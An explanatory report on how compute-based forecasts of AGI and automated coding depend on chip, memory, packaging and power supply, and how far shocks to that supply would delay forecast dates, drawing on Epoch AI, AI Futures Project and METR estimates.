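# How exposed compute-based AI timelines are to energy and hardware supply shocks

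## How a compute-based timeline works and where supply enters it

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI systems. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Developers of the largest systems have multiplied the compute in their training runs by four or five every year for more than a decade, and the systems have improved so regularly that many forecasters use compute to predict when AI will reach a milestone. They estimate how much compute the milestone will need, project how fast compute will grow, and find the year in which it reaches the required amount. The result is a compute-based timeline. A common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

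In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute-based models, along with expert surveys and prediction markets, among the main ways of forecasting when AGI will arrive, and report that their central estimates now fall in the 2030s. They think compute trends, which follow from hardware economics, have real predictive value. But they criticise the influential models for lacking independent validation, and want outsiders to scrutinise the core assumptions as hard as critics scrutinise climate models.

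One of those assumptions is that the compute will be available. Compute depends on factories and power stations as well as budgets, so a war, an export ban, a memory shortage or a jump in energy prices can limit or delay it. Do compute-based timelines give such shocks enough weight? If not, how far should their dates move, or how much wider should their ranges be?

### From dollars to a date

The calculation starts by multiplying spending on hardware by price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, to get compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, calculates price-performance in *GATE* (2025), its simulation model of AI and the economy. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, costs about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a dollar of chips delivers roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Networking, cooling and electricity cost extra.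 In the model, each unit of compute also costs more when worldwide purchases rise sharply, because chip suppliers cannot expand smoothly.

The next multiplier is algorithmic progress, or better methods that get a more capable model out of the same compute. Forecasters multiply raw compute by this gain to get "effective compute", which they compare with the milestone. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), estimated that the effective training compute of the largest AI experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold rise in raw compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. For more recent years, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a gain of about 3x a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. The estimates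 behind *GATE* are lower, equivalent to between 1.7x and 2.5x a year.

Where the milestone sits on this scale is a judgement call. Some forecasters have anchored it to estimates of the human brain's own computation, and others extrapolate from AI's results on tests. Once they have picked a level, the date follows from one line:

years to go = log(target ÷ present level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

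The largest training run that Epoch AI has been able to estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a milestone needs 100 times as much compute and methods don't improve, it is 3.3 years away if the largest run grows 4x a year, and 6.6 years away if it grows 2x a year.

Better methods shorten both waits and narrow the gap between them. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year as well, effective compute grows 12x or 6x a year, and the waits fall to 1.9 and 2.6 years. The delay from slower compute growth shrinks from 3.3 years to about 0.7. It stays that small only if methods improve just as fast when researchers have less compute for experiments.

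But algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties it to the compute available for experiments, with new ideas possibly getting harder to find over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that the link is tight. It attributes 88% of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale, and partly by extrapolation) to two changes: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a rebalancing of model size against training data. The benefit of both depends on scale, so growing compute may have produced much of the progress that forecasters credit to new ideas. If algorithmic progress slowed in step with compute, from 3x to about 1.7x a year, the wait would again double, to 3.7 years.

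Two considerations point the other way. A better method speeds up every chip already in use without anyone buying new hardware, so software can keep improving a fleet that has stopped growing. AI systems may also take over part of the research, which would weaken the link further if progress is limited by people's time rather than by experiments.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 grew 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For models among the ten largest at their release, it grew 5.3x a year over the whole period but only about 4.2x a year after 2018. For the largest language models, growth since 2020 has been roughly 5x a year. These estimates are usually summarized as 4x to 5x a year.

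The trend has predicted training compute reasonably well. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4x a year from there gives about 10²⁵ by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, against an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The slowdown around 2018 is a reason not to treat the trend as a law. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments needed far less hardware than was already available, but past about 10²² FLOP developers had to build large dedicated clusters. If so, hardware supply has already slowed the growth of training compute once.

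Epoch AI also broke down the growth in training compute since 2018. In a typical year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, each chip was 1.41 times as fast, and the run lasted 1.53 times as long. (The product is slightly below the directly measured trend because each figure is missing data for different models.) Only the longer runs required no new hardware, but many runs now take more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects their length to grow just 10% to 20% a year through 2030. To stay on the old trend, developers would have to get more of their growth from newly made chips.

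### The physical chain

In the formula, money buys compute at a going rate. But that compute comes from a chain of suppliers, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, production grows only as fast as the slowest of them. Spending more on one supplier adds little output while another is at capacity.

The chip supply line begins with lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. These machines go into fabs, the factories that make chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's advanced fab capacity, most of it in Taiwan. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC. A new fab takes years to build and equip. Even when a fab is already running, an AI chip ships about 16 weeks after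 the fab makes its processor.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor, and it costs more than any other part of an AI chip. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

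In 2025, AI chip output was limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, not by processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. If wafers ran short, AI companies could try to outbid phone makers for the rest, but little HBM or packaging is left to buy from other users. The main bottleneck also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, and by late 2025 the worst shortage was in HBM. A Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of a 25-year career.

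Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, most of them Taiwanese, build the chips into servers. Cloud companies then install the servers in data centres. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Installation is quick if the building is ready. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, reported that it took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

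Chips can't be used without power, which is slower to supply. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the data centre around it roughly doubles that. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of some 700,000 H100s, needs about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute, projected that the largest single training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, but did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much. Local utilities and grid operators control the power supply in their own territories, rather than one worldwide monopolist, and a new connection or power plant can take years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so American grids matter most.

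### Kinds of shock

A supply shock is an unplanned event that makes an input scarcer or more expensive than forecasters expected. If a forecaster has already built a memory shortage into the growth rate, the shortage is not a shock to that forecast, even if it badly hurts buyers.

In a price shock, the input is still for sale but costs more. The higher price enters the formula through price-performance. If hardware costs 25% more and the budget stays fixed, a developer gets 20% less compute, though a large enough budget makes up the difference. In a quantity shock, nobody can get the needed amount at any price, so spending no longer determines compute in the formula. The same event can be both, as when memory is short worldwide and a rich buyer who outbids the others faces only a price shock while the others go without.

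A one-off loss of compute delays a developer by a fixed amount, while a slowdown in growth adds to the delay for as long as it lasts. Suppose a developer's compute grows 4x a year. If it loses half its compute and then resumes growing at 4x, it reaches its target six months late, whether that target is 100 or 10,000 times its compute before the loss. If growth instead falls to 2x a year, the developer falls another six months behind for each year of the slowdown. If the slowdown lasts until the developer reaches its target, the delay is 3.3 years for the 100x target and 6.6 years for the 10,000x target.

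The delay may be shorter than the six months if the shock spares the factories. For example, a stock of chips might triple in a year, from 1 to 3, because factories deliver 2. If half of the original chips are destroyed, the stock still reaches 2.5 by the end of the year, which is 17% short. A year later, after deliveries of 6, the gap is 6%. Destroying data centres would therefore cause a shorter delay than idling fabs of the same nominal capacity, as long as the fabs stay idle for a while.

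### One run, one company, the world

"Compute" can mean the FLOP used in one training run, the chips that one company uses, or all the AI chips installed in the world (the compute stock). Compute additions are the chips that arrive in a given period.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these rated figures, and most of the sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take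 two. Cumulative sales tripled during 2025, so around two thirds of the chips sold by December had been sold that year. A halt in production stops these additions but doesn't affect chips already running, which is why a fast-growing stock falls behind its trend so quickly.

A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025 and was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating chips, so a leading company can keep growing through a world shortage by taking over chips that others use. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, some 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a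 year. But if two companies that together hold a fifth of the world's compute grow 4x a year while the stock grows 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they can grow little faster than chip production allows.

The final training run, which produces the released model, is the use of compute best protected from a supply shock. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. A company that loses a fifth of its chips can still give the run everything it needs by cutting experiments or the computing used to serve customers. Those cuts slow later progress, because they reduce the revenue that would have paid for more chips and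 the experiments that would have improved the next model's algorithms.

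## What published forecasts assume about supply

Most compute-based forecasters know that chip packaging, memory and power can run short, and several project slower growth for that reason. Few quantify the risk of a blockade, an earthquake or an oil crisis. An expected bottleneck lowers the growth rate and so makes the central date later, whereas a shock that may never happen mostly lengthens the late tail of the forecast and should move the central date only as far as its probability warrants.

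Forecasters also make different kinds of claims. Epoch AI has estimated what developers could build by 2030 and, separately, what they will build if present trends hold. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, publishes dates that its members consider probable if only technical limits slow AI down.

The best-known early forecast, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, expected too little progress. It estimated the effective compute needed to train the equivalent of a human brain, and gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model used the same anchor, added the effect of AI automating research, and gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and his model with current inputs gives a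 median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. At least in this case, the model underestimated compute growth, whereas ignoring a supply shock would cause an overestimate.

### What companies could build by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It looked at four possible limits: power, chips, training data, and the unavoidable delays when a very large model processes data step by step. For each, it conservatively estimated the supply and the largest run that supply would allow, assuming one developer could gather only 10% to 40% of the power and chips. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected power to become the limit first, then chips.

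Epoch AI based its power estimate for a 2030 training run on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x more efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3x longer. Together, these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

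To estimate whether a company could get 6 gigawatts for one training run, Epoch AI assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from roughly 40 gigawatts in 2024 to about 90 in 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

The margin is less secure than it looks, because the 30 gigawatts are the difference between two much larger numbers. If total capacity grows 12% a year, AI's part falls to about 19 gigawatts and the largest run gets 5, which is less than it needs. Epoch AI thinks cloud companies might make up the shortfall by taking capacity from other customers if AI is more profitable. Its full range for the largest run's power supply, 2 to 45 gigawatts, includes both outcomes. At the low end, the largest run would be a tenth of the headline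 size.

The central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. This accounts for several developers dividing up the world's supply and setting some chips aside to serve customers. Even 20 million would allow a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, half the headline figure.

"Feasible" here depends on money and timing. Epoch AI left open whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. It expected that companies could add gas or solar generation within three to five years of deciding to, at about 40% of the cost of the chips, so they would need to decide between 2025 and 2027 to have the power by 2030. It relied largely on chip foundries' expansion plans and utilities' growth forecasts, and companies generally draw up such plans expecting to be able to carry them out. Its ranges allow for interruptions to these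 plans only by being wide.

A year later, Epoch AI made a stronger claim in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It concludes that exponential growth will "likely continue to 2030" as long as investment keeps growing. The largest models would then use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. It lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth could depart from the trend, along with a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and AI that automates research, which could speed growth up. But it found "no single compelling argument" that any of these would halt progress before 2030.

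That is a weaker finding than it sounds, because even when each of several events is unlikely, it can be likely that at least one will happen. If the trend could break in five independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 41%. *AI in 2030* doesn't combine the risks in this way, so its "likely" is a judgement about the trend rather than a calculation from those risks.

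The same projections imply that the largest runs will become more exposed to shortages. Epoch AI expected the stock of AI chips to grow 2.3x a year, or about 64x over five years, while the largest run grows 1,000x. The largest run used about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025, so the largest run in 2030 would need about 40% of the world's AI chips, or about 20% if runs also became twice as long. In a shortage, a developer that needs 2.5% of the chips can usually outbid other buyers for them, but one that needs 20% has far fewer buyers to outbid.

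### Bottlenecks that forecasters built in

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes companies automating AI research during 2027. Its hardware numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

Dean got that rate by multiplying two others. He extrapolated a long-run trend of 1.35x a year in computing power per unit of chip area, and expected the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65x a year. Because packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit the total area, he assumed that raw capacity in both would double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer products are harder to make. The assumed doubling was more optimistic than the suppliers' own figures. TSMC had announced packaging growth of 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix projected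 1.6x growth in demand for its memory. Dean expected processor wafers to become the limit after 2027 and to cut the growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year. With the same 1.35x improvement per unit of area, compute would then grow about 1.7x a year.

Bottlenecks set the pace of Dean's production model, but they only limit how fast suppliers can expand. The model has no term for capacity that suppliers lose. Dean calculated electricity demand by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs, so electricity cannot limit the number of chips. Prices only fall, with the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent dropping from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. The model includes American export controls, but Dean expected poor enforcement, and the controls mainly affect which countries get the chips.

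By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had become more pessimistic about supply. It saw a significant chance that growth would slow soon as companies ran into limits on chips, energy, investment and hiring, so its new model included slower growth in the leading company's compute and workforce. In a reply to a reader, the group said this growth slows further the further ahead the model projects. The change delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about one year, out of a total revision of about five years since AI 2027. The largest part of the revision, two years, came from expecting AI systems to speed up their own development less. A slowdown can matter more in other models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete.

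Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects the sharpest slowdown. Global AI data-centre capacity, measured in gigawatts, used to grow 3.4x a year and now grows about 2.2x. The forecast projects that this rate will fall to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines will be in short supply. Computing power would grow faster than capacity because chips also do more work per watt each year. At the 1.28x annual improvement that Epoch AI measured between 2010 and 2024, it would grow about 1.6x a year.

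In an earlier draft, Europe 2031 took the AI Futures Project's latest projection of 300 gigawatts for 2030, down from 435 in its 2025 forecast, and extended it by fitting an S-shaped curve, which gave 373 gigawatts for 2031. The team used lithography to check the result but did not model it year by year. About 700 machines could in theory make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 if half their capacity went to AI.

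The projection passes the check but leaves little slack. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI chips at the start of 2026, so reaching 373 requires about 343 more. AI would have to use around 40% of everything the machines could produce in those six years, whereas it used about 12% of the most advanced wafers in 2025. The projection therefore assumes that AI companies displace many other buyers of advanced chips and that the machines keep running.

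Some expected slowdowns depend more on investment than on manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors committing hundreds of billions of dollars will wait to see returns before each increase, and that larger projects take longer to finish. In 2026 Epoch AI added that AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, continued compute growth of 4x a year would require spending to more than double annually, which would be possible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years.

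Expected bottlenecks can also make a shock worse. If suppliers are already running at full capacity, as chipmakers now are according to Europe 2031, nobody has spare output to replace what a shock removes.

### How the supply figures have held up

Enough time has passed to compare some of the figures with later estimates.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents (Dean) | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running (Epoch AI) |
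| Growth of that stock in 2025 | 2.1x (Dean); 2.3x a year (Epoch AI, 2025) | About 3x (Epoch AI) |
| Leading company's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million H100-equivalents (Dean) | OpenAI: 1.7 million (Epoch AI) |
| World AI data-centre power, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts (Dean) | About 30 gigawatts (Europe 2031) |

The leading company's figure comes from applying Dean's growth rate of 3.4x a year to his estimate that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. His forecast for the world stock depends slightly on the starting date. Growth of 2.25x a year from 10 million gives about 18 million in December 2025 if it starts in March, and 22 million if it starts in January. The number of chips sold, about 20 million, falls within that range and is the right comparison because Dean was adding up production.

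However, Dean's forecast started from too large a stock and assumed too little growth, and these errors partly cancelled out. He put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, but a stock that tripled to 20 million must have started near 6.7 million. Neither error is large when most estimates of chip sales could be off by a factor of 1.5, but the growth rate matters most for projecting forward, and growth in 2025 was faster than either Dean or Epoch AI had expected. Epoch AI forecast that computing capacity would grow another 2x to 3x in 2026, which would bring the stock to 40 to 60 million by the end of the year, compared with Dean's figure of 40 million.

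Dean underestimated the power needed per H100-equivalent by a factor of two, allowing 750 watts of data-centre power for each in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the chips in Epoch AI's database in January 2026 required more than 10 gigawatts, or nearly 700 watts per H100-equivalent for the chips alone. The rest of the data centre roughly doubles that. Part of the gap may arise because Epoch AI counts each chip at its maximum sustained draw, and some of the chips sold had not yet been installed. Still, AI has already reached roughly the 29 gigawatts that Dean projected for the end of 2026. A scenario built on his figures understates how much electricity the same chips need.

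Epoch AI's 2024 study also underestimated power. Its central estimate, which Epoch AI called arguably conservative, was 30 gigawatts of American AI capacity in 2030. If the United States holds its usual share of about 72% of the world's AI compute, it already had roughly 20 gigawatts' worth of chips at the start of 2026. Not all of those were running, but the ones that were would have needed 13 to 17 gigawatts, about half the 2030 figure.

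The headline projection of a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 could still be met. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run, and growth of 4x a year would reach it in 4.3 years, in late 2029. The margin is smaller than the chip totals suggest, because the growth of the largest runs may have stalled for a while. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, although it was very unsure because companies publish so little.

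Apart from that exception, the AI Futures Project found that compute growth was mostly on pace with its scenario. Overall progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later review in 2026 estimated 70% to 90%. The shortfall came from other parts of the forecast, mainly an overestimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. The forecasters therefore have some reason to worry less about hardware than about the rest of their model.

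But December 2025 is only nine months after Dean's starting point. A forecast that leaves out rare events will do well in most years. We can learn a good deal from its record in those years about how well the forecaster extrapolates, but very little about how much damage a rare event would have done.

### Median dates and their conditions

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed recent dates for a forecast of this type. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a median arrival date of mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a median of late 2029. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had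 moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount.

A further update, due in the second quarter of 2026 but published late, moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again. The dates were similar whether the target was set by task length, by how much AI speeds up programmers or by company revenue. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He got 70% and nearly 90% from the model, but thought those figures too confident.

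Other estimates range more widely, partly because they concern broader milestones. The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* gives 2034 for AGI on its median settings, and that an aggregate of two prediction platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, gives even odds of AGI by 2030. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median estimate was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone.

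None of the group's changes in 2026 came from news about supply. Halstead notes that nobody had updated the model's series for compute and other inputs since December 2025. He would have raised them, because he expected more capital spending than he did in December. Any changes in memory, energy or chip production during the year affected these dates only through the forecasters' personal adjustments, if at all.

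The complaint against such forecasts is that readers take a median as the year when something will probably happen, while the forecaster has set aside wars, embargoes and government action without saying so. In the same update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for such events. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had been assuming the opposite. Anyone who relied on an earlier median could not have known whether it allowed for these events.

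The group decided that its dates would from then on assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". It considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. There is a good case for this, since someone who knows about training runs may know nothing useful about the Taiwan Strait, and a reader can combine a conditional date with a risk estimate from someone who does. Once a forecaster has mixed the two, nobody can separate them. For example, Lifland's allowance for "unknown model limitations and mistakes" helped move his December median from late 2030 to mid-2032. That allowance might already cover a supply shock, but there is no way to tell how much of one.

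The label is useful only if readers can tell what it excludes, and it is unclear how this one applies to much of the supply chain. The group's example of an excluded event is a government slowing AI down. Slow expansion of memory plants presumably counts as a technical limit and is included. A naval blockade is hard to class as technical, but it would limit what anyone could build. The same is true of a fab closed by an earthquake or a data centre that cannot afford its electricity. Epoch AI's condition that investment keeps growing has a similar gap, since a company can have enough money and still be unable to get chips.

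A reader can turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one by supplying a probability for the shock. If there were a 15% chance of a shock large enough to delay the Automated Coder past January 2030, Halstead's conditional 60% chance of arrival by then would fall to 51%, and his median would move to about January 2030. The 15% is only an illustration. A mild shock would lower the 60% by less, because some of the outcomes it delayed would still arrive by that date.

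That adjustment is small beside the gap of several years between Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model. The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing what a given amount of compute will achieve, which helps explain why it spends little effort on shocks. But that uncertainty widens the forecast range in both directions, while nearly all supply shocks can only delay a milestone. The main omission that could make the group's forecasts too late is AI speeding up the design and production of hardware, which its forecasters expect to matter mostly after the Automated Coder arrives. For dates before then, leaving out shocks biases the median towards being too early.

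## How much delay a shortfall of compute would cause

A one-off loss of chips usually costs less time than a lasting slowdown in growth, and a simple example shows how much less. Take a world stock of AI chips that grows 2.5x a year, a rate between the 2.25x that Dean projected and the 3x or so of 2025. Set today's stock at 1. On trend it reaches 2.5 after one year, 6.25 after two and 15.6 after three, so the additions are 1.5, then 3.75, then about 9.4. A logarithm converts any shortfall into a delay:

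delay in years = log(trend stock ÷ actual stock) ÷ log(2.5)

If no chips arrive in the first year, the stock is still 1 when the trend is 2.5, and the delay is exactly one year. If additions then return to the old trend line, the stock stays 1.5 below trend, but this gap causes less delay as the stock grows. Adding 3.75 in the second year brings the stock to 4.75, against a trend of 6.25, and the delay shrinks to log(6.25 ÷ 4.75) ÷ log(2.5) = 0.274 ÷ 0.916 = 0.30 years. After another year, the stock is 14.1 against 15.6, and the delay is 0.11 years, or about six weeks.

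If suppliers pick up where they left off instead, the second year brings only the 1.5 that should have come in the first. The stock is then always where the trend had it a year earlier, and the lost year is lost for good. The formula gives these delays, in years, for a range of shocks:

| Shock | After one year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions for a year, then back on the trend line | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
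| No additions for a year, then a restart from the pre-halt level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Additions halved for a year, then back on the trend line | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Growth of 2x a year from now on | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Growth of 1.25x a year from now on | 0.76 | 1.51 | 2.27 |

The delay in the last row grows much larger over longer periods. A 100-fold increase takes log(100) ÷ log(2.5) = 4.605 ÷ 0.916 = 5.0 years at the old rate, and 4.605 ÷ 0.223 = 20.6 years at 1.25x. Even a fall from 2.5x to 2x, which forecasters might not notice at first in data this noisy, would leave compute 1.2 years behind the old trend after five years. How long a shock lasts and how suppliers recover therefore matter more than how deep it is.

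Getting back on the trend line is hard. Additions in the last normal year were 0.6, so suppliers have to go from 0.6 to nothing to 3.75, which they can do only if they keep building capacity while they deliver no chips. That might be possible if a port closed, and the chips that had piled up behind it would then arrive as well. It would not be possible if the shock wrecked production equipment or stopped the construction of fabs.

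### From slower compute to slower AI

These delays apply to the stock of chips. Forecasting when AI will reach a capability also requires a model of how compute produces it. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker set out a simple one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent may finish much faster. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

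The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

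The derivation takes four steps. Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiment compute grows steadily, that rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so the growth of A equals λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, which grows at rate g, then

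growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This is possible only if ε was also constant, which makes F a power law. The growth rate of time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of time horizon.

The causal claim rests on the equations rather than the data, because two smooth exponentials over six years would fit many theories. But Whitfill and colleagues could test one implication of the equations. If ε is constant, AI models that share their algorithms and differ only in compute should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 both come in several sizes with nearly identical training methods. The team estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's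 directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. When the team replaced each model's actual compute with the minimum that would have trained it equally well, the R² rose to 0.949. The estimated ε is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Two model families are weak evidence for a law, and the team does not call the test decisive.

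One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute to 2030, extends them at the 2029–2030 growth rate, and assumes that price-performance keeps improving as it has since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches a given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen in the years of slow growth.

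Whitfill and colleagues checked two of their assumptions. When they added human researchers to the second equation and let OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They also tried a curve on which ε falls as compute rises, which fitted slightly better (R² of 0.972) and lengthened the delay to week-long tasks from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing, the main forecast understates the delay, but this curve was fitted to the same 30 data points.

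### What METR has measured since

AI has since progressed faster than either line in that forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues started from, the horizon would have reached a 40-hour work week around the start of 2028. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already reached about a work week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027, two years before the old trend line and six years before the slowdown forecast.

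Measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

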